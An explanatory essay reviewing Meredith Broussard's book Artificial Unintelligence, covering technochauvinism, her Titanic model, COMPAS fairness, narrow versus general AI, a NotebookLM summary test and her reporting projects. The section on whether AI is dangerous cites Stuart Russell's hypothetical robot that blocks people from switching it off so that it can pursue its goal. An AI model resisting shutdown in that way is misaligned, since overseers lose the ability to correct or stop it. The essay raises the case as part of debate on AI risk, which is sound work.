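# Meredith Broussard's Artificial Unintelligence (2018): its arguments, structure and reception

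## What kind of book is it, and what is technochauvinism?

*Artificial Unintelligence* (2018), subtitled *How Computers Misunderstand the World*, is a book for general readers by Meredith Broussard, an American software developer turned journalist who teaches data journalism at New York University. MIT Press published it in April 2018, at roughly 240 pages, and in paperback in January 2019. It has since been translated into seven languages. Part of the book is a plain-language primer on computers and artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the rest is first-person reporting, in which Broussard builds or tries out a technology and describes what happened. The book argues against technochauvinism, a word Broussard coined for the assumption that technological solutions are superior to other solutions.

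Broussard has programmed since she was 11. She arrived at Harvard in 1991 to study computer science and was one of six undergraduate women in the subject. She told Harvard Magazine, for *Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), that the experience was exciting and deeply alienating. She graduated in English, then worked at AT&T Bell Labs, where she built automated tests for the telephone network. In *Getting Curious with Jonathan Van Ness & Meredith Broussard* (2022), she told the podcast host that she left the field because she couldn't deal with the sexism. In *Investigating AI* (2025), the commentary she submitted for a doctorate at the University of Westminster, Broussard recalls starting out as a feature writer in 2000 and coming across data journalism around 2011.

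Broussard defines data journalism as finding stories in numbers and using numbers to tell stories. One specialty within it, algorithmic accountability reporting, is important to the book. In an online book chat with Mia Shah-Dand, she described it as investigating algorithms and the people who make them, sometimes by writing one's own algorithms. Her example was a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* story about pricing software.

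The book came out of Broussard's work building AI tools for investigative reporting. Before she could explain how she had reached a conclusion, she had to explain in the classroom and the newsroom what AI is and isn't. Some impatience also motivated the book. She told New Humanist she had realized one day that she had been hearing the same promises about technology for decades, and that very few had come true.

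### The word and the rule

Broussard has defined technochauvinism in several ways, and the version above, from her doctoral commentary, is the mildest. In the book she calls it "the belief that tech is always the solution" (p. 8, quoted in *Artificial Unintelligence*, Jaci Wilkinson's 2019 review for librarians). In the Los Angeles Times' *Talking with Meredith Broussard about 'Artificial Unintelligence'* (2018), it is a bias toward seeing the technological solution as always better than any other.

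Hardly anyone believes this literally, with the "always," and one counterexample refutes it. Technochauvinism makes more sense as a habit of choosing the computer first and never comparing it with anything else, which people can do without holding any doctrine. Broussard told Van Ness it was a "knee jerk reaction." In the book's introduction, she writes that even smart, well-meaning people fall into it, either because they cannot see where a computer's decisions go wrong or because they like computers so much that they want to use them for everything.

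Broussard's remedy is to use the right tool for the task, which is sometimes a computer and sometimes, in the example she returns to most, a book in the hands of a child sitting on a parent's lap. Neither is inherently better. She told the Los Angeles Times that a small child lacks the dexterity for a mouse and may not know left from right, while a board book never runs out of power, "and you can drool on it." In a 2018 interview with Angela Chen for The Verge, she described a summer camp's online form that made her scan her child's immunization record and then type in every dose and date. She estimated that this would take three or four times as long as mailing a photocopy. She wanted the camp to offer both web and paper sign-up because some families don't have the computer access that the form requires.

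The rule is hard to disagree with, but it isn't enough to choose a tool. Broussard wants people to consider repairs, staff, training and the users whom a system shuts out before choosing. Her clearest example of people failing to do this is One Laptop per Child, a program to give schoolchildren cheap laptops. By her account, the organizers found that many rural pupils had no electricity at home, so they added a hand crank. They had not planned for technical support or for teachers who lacked lesson plans, and people ended up using the laptops for films, television and pornography.

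The Common Core, a set of American school standards, is a less clear case. Broussard presents the controversy over it as an example of what happens when people apply engineering solutions to social problems. When the Los Angeles Times interviewer asked whether that made the Common Core technochauvinism, she said she didn't know that it did, though she saw an element of technochauvinism in some of the smaller decisions. Her answer seems right. The term is hard to apply because it describes a fault in how people choose. A bad outcome doesn't reveal what the planners assumed, because projects can go wrong for many other reasons.

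Broussard also ties technochauvinism to several related beliefs. *Book Review: Meredith Broussard's Artificial Unintelligence*, written by a student for a course at the City University of New York, quotes a passage from page 8 that includes two of them. The first is that computers are more objective than people because they reduce questions to mathematics, and the second is that social problems would disappear if the world used more computers and used them properly. Clem Guthro's library-journal review, *Artificial Unintelligence*, adds technolibertarian values, meaning a preference for individual freedom over government applied to the online world. A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. For example, a school administrator may trust a test score because it is a number and have no view on regulation. Broussard allows for this when she distinguishes technochauvinism from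 technological utopianism. She told The Verge that she doesn't think executives who make decisions about technology are dreaming of a better world. In the same interview, she described realism as the opposite of technochauvinism.

The book's title could pass for an insult to the user. Broussard heads that off in the introduction: "it's the computer that's artificially unintelligent, not the person." A computer executes a command, waits for the next one, and has no stake in either. People are always intelligent, she writes, but when they rely exclusively on computation to settle complex social questions they are relying on artificial unintelligence. (By the same reasoning the subtitle has to be figurative, since a thing that understands nothing can't misunderstand either.)

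### The twelve chapters

Broussard describes the book as a collection of stories with a purpose, linked in a chain. She arranges its twelve chapters in three parts.

"How Computers Work" has four chapters. In "Hello, Reader", Broussard states her argument and outlines the book. "Hello, World" covers programs, the machinery that runs them and the data that people put into them. In "Hello, AI", she distinguishes general AI, the humanlike machines of film, from narrow AI, the mathematical systems built for specific tasks, which she says is the only kind that exists. "Hello, Data Journalism" introduces her trade. In the review *Artificial unintelligence*, Tom Wilson (2018) says that readers who already know about computers and AI can start with this fourth chapter.

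The part titled "When Computers Don't Work" has five chapters and takes up more than half the text. In "Why Poor Schools Can't Win at Standardized Tests," Broussard writes software to find out whether Philadelphia's schools own the textbooks that match the state's exams. "People Problems" is the historical chapter. In "Machine Learning: The DL on ML," the longest chapter in the book at 34 pages, she explains step by step a program that predicts which passengers survived the *Titanic*. She put it there because readers need it for the next chapter, "This Car Won't Drive Itself," about her rides in driverless cars. The part closes with "Popular Doesn't Mean Good," in which she argues that machine-learning techniques encourage people to confuse what is popular with what is good.

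The last three chapters make up "Working Together." Broussard conceived the first two as a pair. "On the Startup Bus" describes a pizza-calculating company she founded during a cross-country hackathon, a contest to build software in a few days, and "Third-Wave AI" describes campaign finance software. She calls the first project popular but not good and the second good but not popular. "Aging Computers" looks ahead and, according to Guthro, points to research groups such as the AI Now Institute that press for more responsible computing.

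### Building software as a way of reporting

An immersion journalist joins a community, takes part in what it does and reports from the inside. Broussard applies this method to technology. She can code, so she builds the technology she writes about and appears in the story as a character, letting the reader learn along with her. In *Investigating AI* she calls some of these projects "performative software development," done to reveal an underlying social problem, and names the stunt reporting of Ida B. Wells and Nellie Bly among her models. She explains difficult technology in ordinary words.

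Broussard's method works well for showing, step by step, how a system goes wrong, because she was there and understood the code. It is much less useful for judging how often systems go wrong. She acknowledges that any hackathon would have served for chapter 10 and that she chose the one that seemed most provocative.

The smallest of these exercises is in chapter 2, which takes its title from the convention that the first program anyone writes in a new language displays the words "Hello, world." In October 2024 Broussard had NotebookLM, a Google AI tool, summarize the book chapter by chapter. According to the summary, the reader types the phrase into a word processor and prints it, then displays it with a one-line command in the programming language Python, and finally puts the command in a loop to display the phrase repeatedly, and none of these ways is inherently better. Broussard did not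 correct that description and judged the summary close to reasonable.

She did catch an error further down, where NotebookLM turned a count of pockets into pocket money. Her chapter describes kindergarteners who tally all the pockets in their classroom each week and, being new to counting, never get it quite right. Her point was that every dataset, like the children's tally, contains human and mathematical mistakes.

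The exercise is trivial, but it lets a beginner compare a computer with a simpler tool on a job that both can do. The program has no advantage for a single greeting. It gains one with the loop, because computers are very good at doing mathematical tasks quickly, over and over, as Broussard told New Humanist. Typing the command also shows the reader that nothing in it resembles a mind.

### "People Problems": where the belief came from

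Audiences at Broussard's talks asked more about chapter 6 than about any other. She says she wrote it to show how specific people, acting on their dreams and goals, made deliberate choices that shaped scientific knowledge, business rhetoric and even the law around technology.

Broussard's central figure is Marvin Minsky, the late MIT scientist commonly known as the father of AI. She told The Verge that mainstream beliefs about technology owe much to the utopian visions of a very small and homogeneous group of people like him. According to Guthro's summary of the chapter, these men absorbed the communalism of the 1960s along with a libertarian politics that put radical individuality and unrestricted speech above government or the social good. Stewart Brand, who published the countercultural *Whole Earth Catalog*, and the investor Peter Thiel are associated with that politics.

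Communes and libertarians make an odd couple. Broussard's explanation, as she gave it to the Los Angeles Times, is that when the communes failed, their advocates took the same ideology into cyberspace, where it failed again. She sees a trace of this in the internet's lack of national territories, since many of the people who made it believed they could build a new world beyond government. (China's filtering of foreign websites suggests that governments could draw borders online once they cared to.)

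The historian Fred Turner (2017), in *Don't Be Evil*, also traces Silicon Valley's faith in technology to 1960s communalism. He distinguishes two countercultures: the New Left, which did politics in order to change politics, and the New Communalists, who turned away from politics and bureaucracy and took part in the largest wave of commune building in American history between 1966 and 1973. He traces the technology industry's outlook to the New Communalists, so blaming "the counterculture" as a whole would be too broad.

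The chapter also discusses who gets to count as clever. Mary Heath (2021), in *Meredith Broussard, Artificial Unintelligence*, reports Broussard's argument that people expect an expert in one field to be an expert in all of them, and that a cult that values "genius" over hard work, together with white male bias, plays down social skills and drives others out. Heath connects this with what Broussard calls positive asymmetry, the habit in technology circles of welcoming praise for a new idea and shunning its critics. Broussard draws on her own experience at Harvard, where she knew two of the five other women studying computer science with her and the other three "felt like a rumor." Harvard Magazine cited Pew Research Center figures showing that women's share of American computing jobs fell from 34 percent in 1990 to 25 percent by 2021, although women made up 38 percent of Harvard's own computer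 science students in 2019–20.

Broussard's portrait of these men is harsh. The reviewer for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) thought her hostility often took her "over the top," and mentioned her claims that technochauvinists do not believe social norms apply to them and that many adopt a far-right "anarcho-capitalist" ideology. Wilson accepted the link between technochauvinism and libertarian contempt for regulation, and gave the resignation of Uber's chief, Travis Kalanick, as an example.

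This history partly explains the industry's rhetoric and its dislike of regulation, and it helps explain why certain faults went unnoticed for so long. Broussard's example is Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor who found that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for things like bail bonds. Broussard says Sweeney noticed this because her own name is Latanya rather than Christine.

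The history explains much less about why a school district buys tablets. Most officials who sign such contracts never lived on a commune or read Minsky, and if Broussard is right that executives aren't utopians, something else must be influencing them. She suggested one such influence to Van Ness: a "mania for efficiency" that she regards as part of capitalism. Salesmanship and tight budgets are other possibilities.

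The origin of a belief also doesn't show that it is false. If people came to trust computers because a few admired men did, and not because anyone had compared results, they have little reason for their confidence and ought to check. But they might find that the computer does better. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of where it came from, without checking it. Sweeney's searches are evidence against the idea that software is neutral, and they would be equally strong evidence if women with no interest in communes had written all the software.

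## What limits does Broussard say computers have, and does the argument hold?

Whatever first made people trust computers, Broussard's case that they trust them too much depends on what computers can and can't do. She makes that case in pieces, across several chapters and interviews. In order, the pieces are these:

1. Computers only calculate. "It's a machine for doing math," Broussard told Van Ness, and she includes tasks that don't look like math. Image-recognition software turns a photograph into a grid of numbers and compares the shapes on the grid with shapes already in memory.
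2. Data are socially constructed. People choose what to count and how to count it, and they miscount, like the kindergarteners with their pockets.
3. Models repeat the patterns in their data. Broussard's example, in a New York University press release on Newswise, is pricing. If companies base their pricing algorithms on the world as it is, women and poor and minority customers will pay more.
4. Social problems include things that nobody recorded. Machine learning ignores social factors, in Guthro's summary, unless someone has coded them in a form the computer can calculate with.
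5. So computation alone can't settle social problems.

Broussard is right that computers only calculate, but that rules out very little. She told The Verge that a computer can do anything you can turn into math, and people keep finding more things to turn into math. In his Philadelphia Inquirer review, *Meredith Broussard’s ‘Artificial Unintelligence’*, Glenn Altschuler (2018) compares her position with that of the philosopher John Searle, who argued that the symbols a computer handles have no meaning except what someone outside the machine gives them. Even if Searle is right, a program that understands nothing can give correct answers, and a school or a court mostly wants to know how often it does.

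The claim about data is stronger. Heath lists the book's reasons for calling all data dirty: some factors resist measurement, some records are missing, and people shaped the records that exist. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen independently reaches a similar view in *The Limits of Data*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Nguyen worries that the institutional demand to be "objective" leads even well-meaning policymakers to ignore a crucial part of the world. That complaint is about bureaucracies, though, and would apply even to one that didn't use computers.

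Models don't always just repeat the patterns in their data. Broussard uses AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a professional at the board game Go, to show how much human labor goes into such systems. Heath says it was trained on 30 million human games, but DeepMind reported 30 million board positions, taken from far fewer games. In October 2017, six months before the book came out, DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules, practiced against itself and beat an earlier version 100 games to none. This method suits Go because the rules determine who has won. Parole hearings can't be simulated and scored in the same way, so Broussard's point about inherited patterns mostly holds for social decisions.

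People miss unrecorded facts too. Broussard told Van Ness about welfare caseworkers, described in Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, who used to keep a drawer of cash. A caseworker who knew a young mother could hand her $10 or $20 for diapers at the end of the month, whereas an automated system makes her clear so many hurdles that she may give up. The caseworker had useful knowledge that no database held, but a caseworker who knows a client may also dislike her. Choosing between caseworkers and an automated system requires comparing their mistakes, which the five steps don't do.

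### Three claims in one

Broussard's conclusion that computation "can't" settle social problems could mean that no computer ever will, that the computers of 2018 couldn't, or that people shouldn't let a computer decide however well it performs. She moves among these meanings without saying so, though each needs different evidence.

According to Guthro, Broussard holds that the AI of Hollywood is "computationally impossible," but the steps above establish only that it would have to run on mathematics and imperfect data. Her argument is not a proof of impossibility like Alan Turing's, which showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

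A limit of current technology is easy to mistake for a permanent one. Nikita Aggarwal (2019) opens a *Book Review* for the London School of Economics with Google Translate producing the phrase "dead bathroom." She explains that the software couldn't catch the nonsense because it couldn't understand meaning. Language models now routinely catch such errors, though they are still statistical systems fitted to text. Translation has improved whether or not these models understand the phrase in Searle's sense.

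Broussard's case is strongest on the separate question of what people ought to delegate to computers. Aggarwal gives parole and college admission as examples of decisions that depend on sensitive value judgments. A prisoner may reasonably want reasons from someone accountable for them, even if a program is more accurate. That doesn't mean the program should have no part in the decision.

### Predicting who survived the *Titanic*

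All three claims come up in chapter 7, where Broussard fits a model to data on the *Titanic*'s passengers. The standard file for this exercise covers 891 people and comes from Kaggle, a website that runs data-science competitions. *Classification of Titanic Passenger Data and Chances of Surviving the Disaster* (2018) reproduces some of its rows. Each row lists a passenger's name, sex, age, class, fare, ticket, cabin, port of embarkation and number of relatives aboard, with a 1 if the passenger survived and a 0 if not. For example, the row for Mr. Braund, a 22-year-old who paid £7.25 to travel third class, has a 0 because he died.

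A decision tree sorts such cases through a series of true-or-false questions, according to Packt's *decision trees*, a programming tutorial. The software builds the tree by testing the available questions and keeping whichever leaves the groups least mixed. In the whole file 342 people survived, and if you draw two passengers at random, there is a 47 percent chance that one lived and the other died. If you first divide the file by sex and draw both passengers from the same group, the chance falls to 33 percent on average. Dividing first class from the rest lowers it only to 43 percent, so the software divides the passengers by sex first.

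In the file, 233 of the 314 women and girls survived, as did 109 of the 577 men and boys. If the tree stops there and predicts that all female passengers live and all male passengers die, it is right about 233 female and 468 male passengers, or 701 of 891 (79 percent). Predicting that everyone died is right 62 percent of the time. *How to Survive the Titanic with Machine Learning*, a set of slides on Speaker Deck, gives about 77 percent for the same rule and about 79 percent after adding wealth.

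The university's press release on Newswise says Broussard's model was 97 percent accurate. That almost certainly means it was right about 97 percent of the passengers used to build it. Because fares differ by pennies, a decision tree with no limit on its questions can keep dividing passengers until nearly every group contains one person, or several who all lived or all died, which amounts to memorizing the list. The usual precaution is to set some passengers aside while building the tree and test it on them. Broussard described that procedure in a 2019 keynote, according to Sourcegraph's *Strange Loop 2019*. On passengers set aside this way, simple trees do little better than the rule about women and men. The press release presents the 97 percent as AI getting things right for the wrong reasons, but a good part of it probably comes from memorization.

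The release also names fare as the most important factor in survival. But predicting that only first-class passengers survived is correct for 605 people, while the rule based on sex is correct for 701. The usual importance scores for decision trees favor columns with many different values, because these offer more places to divide the list. Fare has hundreds of values, while sex has two. A reader who trusted the score would misunderstand the disaster, which rather supports Broussard's wider point about trusting output.

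In the keynote, as Sourcegraph summarizes it, Broussard explained the class difference in survival by saying that second- and third-class passengers were locked in their corridors until first class had reached the lifeboats. This is hard to believe of second class, since 70 of its 76 women in the file survived. For third class the claim is disputed, and the British inquiry of 1912 rejected the charge of deliberate discrimination.

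Broussard's main lesson is about missing information, some of which is missing from the columns themselves. According to *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019), the gaps in ages, fares and ports of embarkation don't fall at random, and whoever builds the model has to decide how to fill them. Gilbey, who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education, noted that such decisions nearly always reflect the developer's assumptions and background.

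The Titanic dataset also leaves out some facts entirely. Broussard tells of Jack and Milton, two friends travelling in first class, who helped load the lifeboats and then had to jump. Milton went straight down the side and died, while Jack leapt as far out as he could and lived. Sourcegraph's account of the keynote treats this as a difference that no one could capture mathematically, but the length of a jump can be measured. Nobody measured these two, and two jumps would be too few to learn from.

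The loading of the lifeboats affected far more people. Second Officer Charles Lightoller, who ran the port side, testified that he asked the captain whether to get women and children into the boats. The captain replied, "Yes, and lower away." The survivor Archibald Gracie included this testimony in his chapter on the port side (Observatory's *Chapter 6*). On the starboard side, officers let men board when no women were there, as Gracie describes in Observatory's *Chapter 7*. A man's chances therefore depended partly on where he went and how an officer understood the order, and the Kaggle file records neither. Gracie also noticed few women near the starboard boats, so the officers' readings of the order can't account for the whole difference. Some other versions of the passenger list have a lifeboat column, but it's of little use for prediction because getting into a lifeboat was nearly the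 same as surviving.

Better records would therefore improve the model, so this part of the argument concerns one particular data file. Broussard's objection to using the model for insurance would apply even if the model were perfect. She imagines an insurer using it to charge first-class passengers less, and objects that "we shouldn't penalize people for not being rich enough to travel first class."

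### Popular, good and fair

In Chapter 9, Broussard argues that computers lack standards as well as facts. She told The Verge that with a large enough dataset, a programmer doesn't need to know anything about its subject. Given millions of recordings of people asking about the weather, software can connect the sound of the word to a program that fetches the temperature. Autocomplete works the same way. When someone in Georgia types "GA", it may suggest peaches or football because people nearby searched for those. It doesn't filter for quality, and plenty of things are popular without being good, "like racism or ramen burgers." Relying on popularity also encourages cheating. Broussard told the Los Angeles Times that people were bound to game a system like Facebook in every way they could think of.

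This is a fair description of systems that learn from clicks, but machine learning doesn't inherently favor what is popular. A model learns to predict whatever its makers gave it as the right answer. If doctors have checked every diagnosis in the data, it learns from their judgment. Companies use clicks because they are plentiful and cost less than doctors' time. Chatbot makers now add a stage of training on people's ratings of answers. These ratings give them a rough measure of quality, although raters may also reward an answer for being pleasant.

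Broussard's most serious example of a number used in place of a judgment is COMPAS, a Northpointe program that scores defendants from one to ten on their likelihood of reoffending. Third Bit's *Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2026) recounts an investigation of the program's use in Broward County, Florida, which Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson of ProPublica published in May 2016. They found that 45 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among defendants who did reoffend, 48 percent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants.

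Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong test. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and by that measure the program treated the races about equally. In ProPublica's own data, 63 percent of Black defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 59 percent of white defendants with higher scores.

Both sides had calculated correctly. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan soon proved that these kinds of fairness conflict. Suppose 50 people reoffend in one group of 100 and 20 in another. A program catches 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, including 20 of the 50 who don't reoffend, a false-alarm rate of 40 percent. In the second it flags 20 people, including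 8 of the 80 who don't reoffend, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Unless the groups reoffend at equal rates or the predictions are perfect, these three rates can't all be equal across the groups.

Broussard told Van Ness that there was "no way mathematically" for COMPAS to treat Black and white defendants fairly. More precisely, COMPAS could not be fair by every common measure at once. The same constraint applies to a human judge who sorts defendants into risky and safe, so it isn't a limit of computers. Someone has to decide which error matters more, and more data can't settle that question. The data are also a problem because they count arrests, and police don't look equally hard for crime everywhere.

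### General and narrow AI

Broussard's claim that only narrow AI exists applies to the whole field, unlike the earlier limits, which concern particular uses. In a passage from the introduction, which she reprints in her doctoral commentary, she adds that computer scientists "gave up on general AI in the 1990s" and that general AI is now called Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence, or GOFAI.

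The second of those statements is a mistake, because "GOFAI" refers to a method, not to how general a system is meant to be. The philosopher John Haugeland coined the term in 1985 for the approach that dominated early AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Many GOFAI programs were narrow. Expert systems, which apply rules written down from specialists' knowledge, are a standard example, and Broussard built her own reporting software as a variation on them. If GOFAI meant general AI, her textbook database would count as general AI.

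The claim that everyone gave up on general AI in the 1990s is exaggerated but partly true. After years of disappointment, most researchers did turn to specific problems with measurable results. But a minority revived the goal in the 2000s as "artificial general intelligence", and DeepMind's founders adopted it as their aim in 2010. OpenAI published a charter about building such systems in April 2018, the month Broussard's book came out. The charter defines them by their ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work and doesn't mention sentience.

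Neither of the book's two categories fits a machine like that. General AI, as Broussard describes it, thinks like a person and might become conscious, while narrow AI does a specific task. A single leading model of late 2026 can write and repair software for hours, prove new theorems, translate and answer questions about a photograph, and nobody had to build a separate system for each task. These models are still unreliable in odd ways. They may misread a picture that any child could describe, or answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it. Their abilities give little reason to think they are conscious, but do make "narrow" the wrong word for them. Broussard's assurance to Van Ness that "machine learning is narrow A.I." is now out of date, though her remark that it's "just math" is still true.

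### The NotebookLM test

To test NotebookLM, Broussard gave it a PDF of her book and asked for a summary 13 times, once per chapter by her count. At the time, the tool ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 model. She chose this book because she knew that a dataset commonly used to train AI included it without her permission, and she expected the extra exposure to help the tool.

She found the results flat and repetitive, though she thought several were close to adequate. Footnotes linked to unrelated passages. When she asked the software to critique the book, it described the complete text she had uploaded as excerpts. When it critiqued its own summaries, it recommended less bold type.

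Broussard was most interested in the error about pockets. She had written of "kindergarten pocket data collectors," which the summary turned into "pocket money collected by kindergarteners." She explains that language models produce text one piece at a time, choosing a statistically likely continuation, and "money" follows "pocket" far more often than "data" does. She checked this on Google Trends, which measures what people search for. "Pocket money" was common, while "pocket data" barely registered, and most of what did appear concerned a Malaysian company called PocketData. She concluded that language models select words that are popular, not good, which updates the argument of chapter 9.

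Her explanation is plausible but incomplete. A language model calculates which word is likely given all the text in its input, which here included the book. The same summaries contain "Pizzafy," the name of her hackathon company, which can't have been a popular word, so models don't always choose common phrases. Google Trends is also indirect evidence, since it counts searches and not the text a model trained on.

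The test is a very weak measure of what such systems can do. Broussard used one product on one book, asked once per chapter, and marked the answers herself, with no summaries by other people to compare them with. She caught a real error of a kind that readers should watch for. But her findings can't be used to estimate how often Gemini 1.5 made such errors in 2024, let alone how often its successors make them.

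### Is AI dangerous?

Broussard objected to another line in the summaries, about technology that "threatens" our lives. Broussard writes that she usually tries to reassure people that AI is "not an existential threat, merely another technology." After explaining in chapter 4 how software recommends songs, she adds that a process so procedural shouldn't make anyone expect machines to rise up and take over. She was blunter with Van Ness: "killer robots are not coming." (The book's own conclusion, as Altschuler quotes it, complains of flying robots that "at worst drop bombs.")

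This is a good answer to the films, but not to researchers who worry about AI for other reasons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the danger comes from competence combined with badly chosen goals. In his example, a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off. A sufficiently capable robot with only that goal therefore has a reason to stop people from reaching the switch, even if it is entirely procedural and has no feelings or wish to live.

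Russell's reply doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. A catastrophe would also require machines to have enough power over things that matter and people to fail to correct them in time. Broussard could dispute either point. But she can't dismiss the worry by saying that computers have no minds, because chapter 9 is largely about the harm that mindless systems do when people give them the wrong goal.

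## What did her own investigations and experiments show?

Much of the book's evidence comes from software Broussard built and machines she tried herself. The first project began with her son's first-grade homework. He needed a list of natural resources and already had air and water, so she suggested oil, gas and coal. He told her those didn't count because they weren't on the list his teacher had given. Broussard had once taught a preparation course for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and she decided to look for a way to beat the state exam he would start taking in third grade.

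### Textbooks in Philadelphia

Broussard (2014) first told this story in The Atlantic article "Why Poor Schools Can't Win at Standardized Testing," and it later became chapter 5. After six months of work with a team of developers, she concluded that the way to beat the test was to read the right textbook. Three companies dominated both tests and textbooks, and the graders wanted answers that used the books' wording. In 2009 the exam asked third graders to write down an even three-digit number and explain how they arrived at it. One child who gave a correct number got one point out of two because the answer lacked the expected explanation. Everyday Math, the series most Philadelphia elementary schools used, covers that explanation in detail.

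Broussard then tried to find out whether the schools owned the books. The district couldn't tell her which curriculum each school used, but it had an inventory database. She wrote a program, Stacked Up, that compared the number of copies recorded at each school with the number of pupils. In 2012–13 the average school had 27 percent of the books in the district's recommended curriculum, and at least 10 schools had none, according to their own records. She estimated that supplying all the missing books would cost $68 million.

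These figures depend on the inventory, which Broussard found to be unreliable when she visited schools. The database listed zero copies of a calculus book at the Academy at Palumbo, a selective public school, but she and a math teacher found 24 new copies in a box in a locked office. The calculus teacher was using a different book, which a friend had helped her get from a school that was closing. Broussard thought that $68 million was more likely too low than too high, but the errors at Palumbo inflated the figure, because the program counted both sets of books as missing. Other schools may have listed books that they had lost, which would make the figure too low, and nobody knows which kind of error was more common.

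Her best example of a school with both a book shortage and low scores is Tilden Middle School, which had 42 copies of its reading textbook for 117 eighth graders. Their average reading score was 29.4 percent, against 57.9 percent across the district. More books might not have closed the gap, because schools that are short of books also tend to have poorer pupils, and poverty could lower the scores by itself. The article also doesn't show that this book contained the answers to Pennsylvania's exam. Houghton Mifflin published the book, while the company that graded the exam was a partner of McGraw-Hill.

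To separate the effect of textbooks from that of poverty, a researcher needs to compare schools that are alike except for their textbook funding. Holden (2016), in *Buy the Book*, found such schools in California, where the state had settled a lawsuit over school conditions by giving low-scoring schools a one-time $96.90 per pupil for textbooks. An elementary school qualified if it scored 643 or less on the state's performance index in 2003. Schools just above and just below that cutoff should be very similar, so if their results later diverge, the money is the likely reason.

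Scores in elementary schools just below the line rose by about 0.07 of a standard deviation per pupil, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The gain was small, but so was the money, and Education Week (2016) compared the gain with the effect of cutting class sizes by 10. Scores had already risen slightly in 2004, before the money arrived, which makes the result a little less certain. Holden found no effect in middle schools, the level Tilden belongs to, or in high schools, though his estimates there were too imprecise to rule one out.

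Books also have to suit the children. In *Textbooks and the Paradox of Standards*, Glewwe, Kremer and Moulin (2004) evaluated a program that gave textbooks to randomly chosen primary schools in rural Kenya. Scores rose only among pupils already in the top two-fifths. Innovations for Poverty Action (2013) explains that the books were in English, most pupils' third language, and went with a curriculum meant for an elite. Philadelphia's schools are very different from rural Kenya's, but there too a child who can't follow a book won't gain much from having a copy.

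Together, these studies make it plausible that Philadelphia's shortage hurt some pupils, though probably by much less than the gap at Tilden. In the book's introduction, Broussard calls a book in a child's hands "quite effective" and wonders why schools spend so much on technology instead. Neither her investigation nor Holden's study compared books with computers, so they don't support this broader comparison.

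The day after the article appeared, Ladner (2014) objected in *The Atlantic Article that Should Have Been Called “Why Poor Students Should ...”* that the district wasn't poor. He wrote that it spent $20,000 per pupil a year and simply had other priorities. Tilden's figures support him. The 75 missing reading books cost about $8,600 at $114.75 each, while spending on 117 pupils at his rate comes to $2.3 million. But Tilden's textbook allowance was $30.30 per pupil to cover all subjects. The district cut that to zero the next year, so a principal could be unable to buy books even though the district could afford them.

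Her firmest finding is that the district didn't know what books it had. It had built the inventory system after a student told a public meeting in 2009, "I don't have a book." Then budget cuts removed many of the staff who would have counted the books. By the time Broussard asked, one official was collecting checklists from principals and typing them into a spreadsheet. This finding supports her view that software is useless without people to run it, and it holds whether or not textbooks raise test scores.

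### Bailiwick and the reporter in the loop

Stacked Up was a variation on an expert system, a program that applies specialists' "if this, then that" rules to the facts of a case. For textbooks, one rule might be that a school needs a copy of its reading book for every eighth grader, and another that a school with fewer copies than eighth graders has a shortage. Given Tilden's numbers, such a program would report that the school was 75 books short.

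People once promoted expert systems as replacements for doctors and lawyers. Broussard writes that human knowledge turned out to be too complex for that, and that journalism doesn't need it anyway. Her version, the Story Discovery Engine, gives a reporter the relevant data and leaves the reporter to decide whether there is a story and investigate. Palumbo is a good argument for this design, because a program that drew its own conclusions would have reported that the school had no calculus books, whereas Broussard went there and looked in the box.

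This is a human-in-the-loop system, in which a person makes or checks the decisions that matter. It is the book's main alternative to handing decisions over to computers. In chapter 11, Broussard applies this approach to a second subject, campaign finance. She interviewed leading campaign finance reporters about the tools they used and wanted, and picked out the kinds of stories they wrote most often. She then worked out which people, organizations and payments those stories involved, matched them to entries in several public datasets, and joined the datasets. The result, Bailiwick, took a year to plan and build. It collected new filings from the Federal Election Commission every night and reloaded all of the commission's data once a week. On January 1, 2017, it held 94.2 million records.

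Broussard says that Bailiwick's use by editors and journalists validated its effectiveness. Her example is the editor of a travel site who heard her speak at a conference at Stanford. By the end of the questions, he had found a story idea about politicians' travel expenses and assigned a writer to it. This shows that the software could do what she designed it to do, but not how many stories came of it or whether the same reporters would have found them with a spreadsheet. According to MacSurfer's *Artificial Unintelligence, book review*, the book concludes that a human with a machine can outperform either alone, a comparison Broussard didn't run.

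In mid-2017 the commission changed the format of its data feed, and Broussard shut Bailiwick down before the book describing it came out. The program's rules were sound, but it relied on files whose format the commission could change. A programmer could have updated the code that read them, then done it again after the next change. Philadelphia's inventory failed for a similar reason, except that it needed continuing work from clerks rather than programmers. Both failures support Broussard's advice to account for upkeep and staff before choosing a computer, but neither reveals a limit on what computers can do.

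The pizza calculator in chapter 10, which Broussard's team built on a hackathon bus, illustrates the same point with a smaller project. According to MacSurfer's summary, hackathons mostly produce "vaporware" that never becomes a product, because lasting software takes more than a sleepless week to build. Bailiwick didn't last either, despite a year's work and the support of a research fellowship.

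### Driverless cars

In 2007 Broussard rode in a driverless car that a University of Pennsylvania team had built for the Urban Challenge, a race run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. She writes that the computerized driver "almost killed me in a Boeing parking lot." The car nearly hit a cement wall, and one of the engineers shrugged and said, "It happens." (It went on to finish the race that November, one of only six cars to do so.)

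Ten years later, Broussard couldn't find a company in Pittsburgh that would give her a ride, so she posed as a customer and test-drove a Tesla. The salesman told her that regulations barred him from turning on Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance software. MacSurfer reports that she concluded it doesn't really work. She may have had other grounds, but a drive with the software off couldn't support that conclusion.

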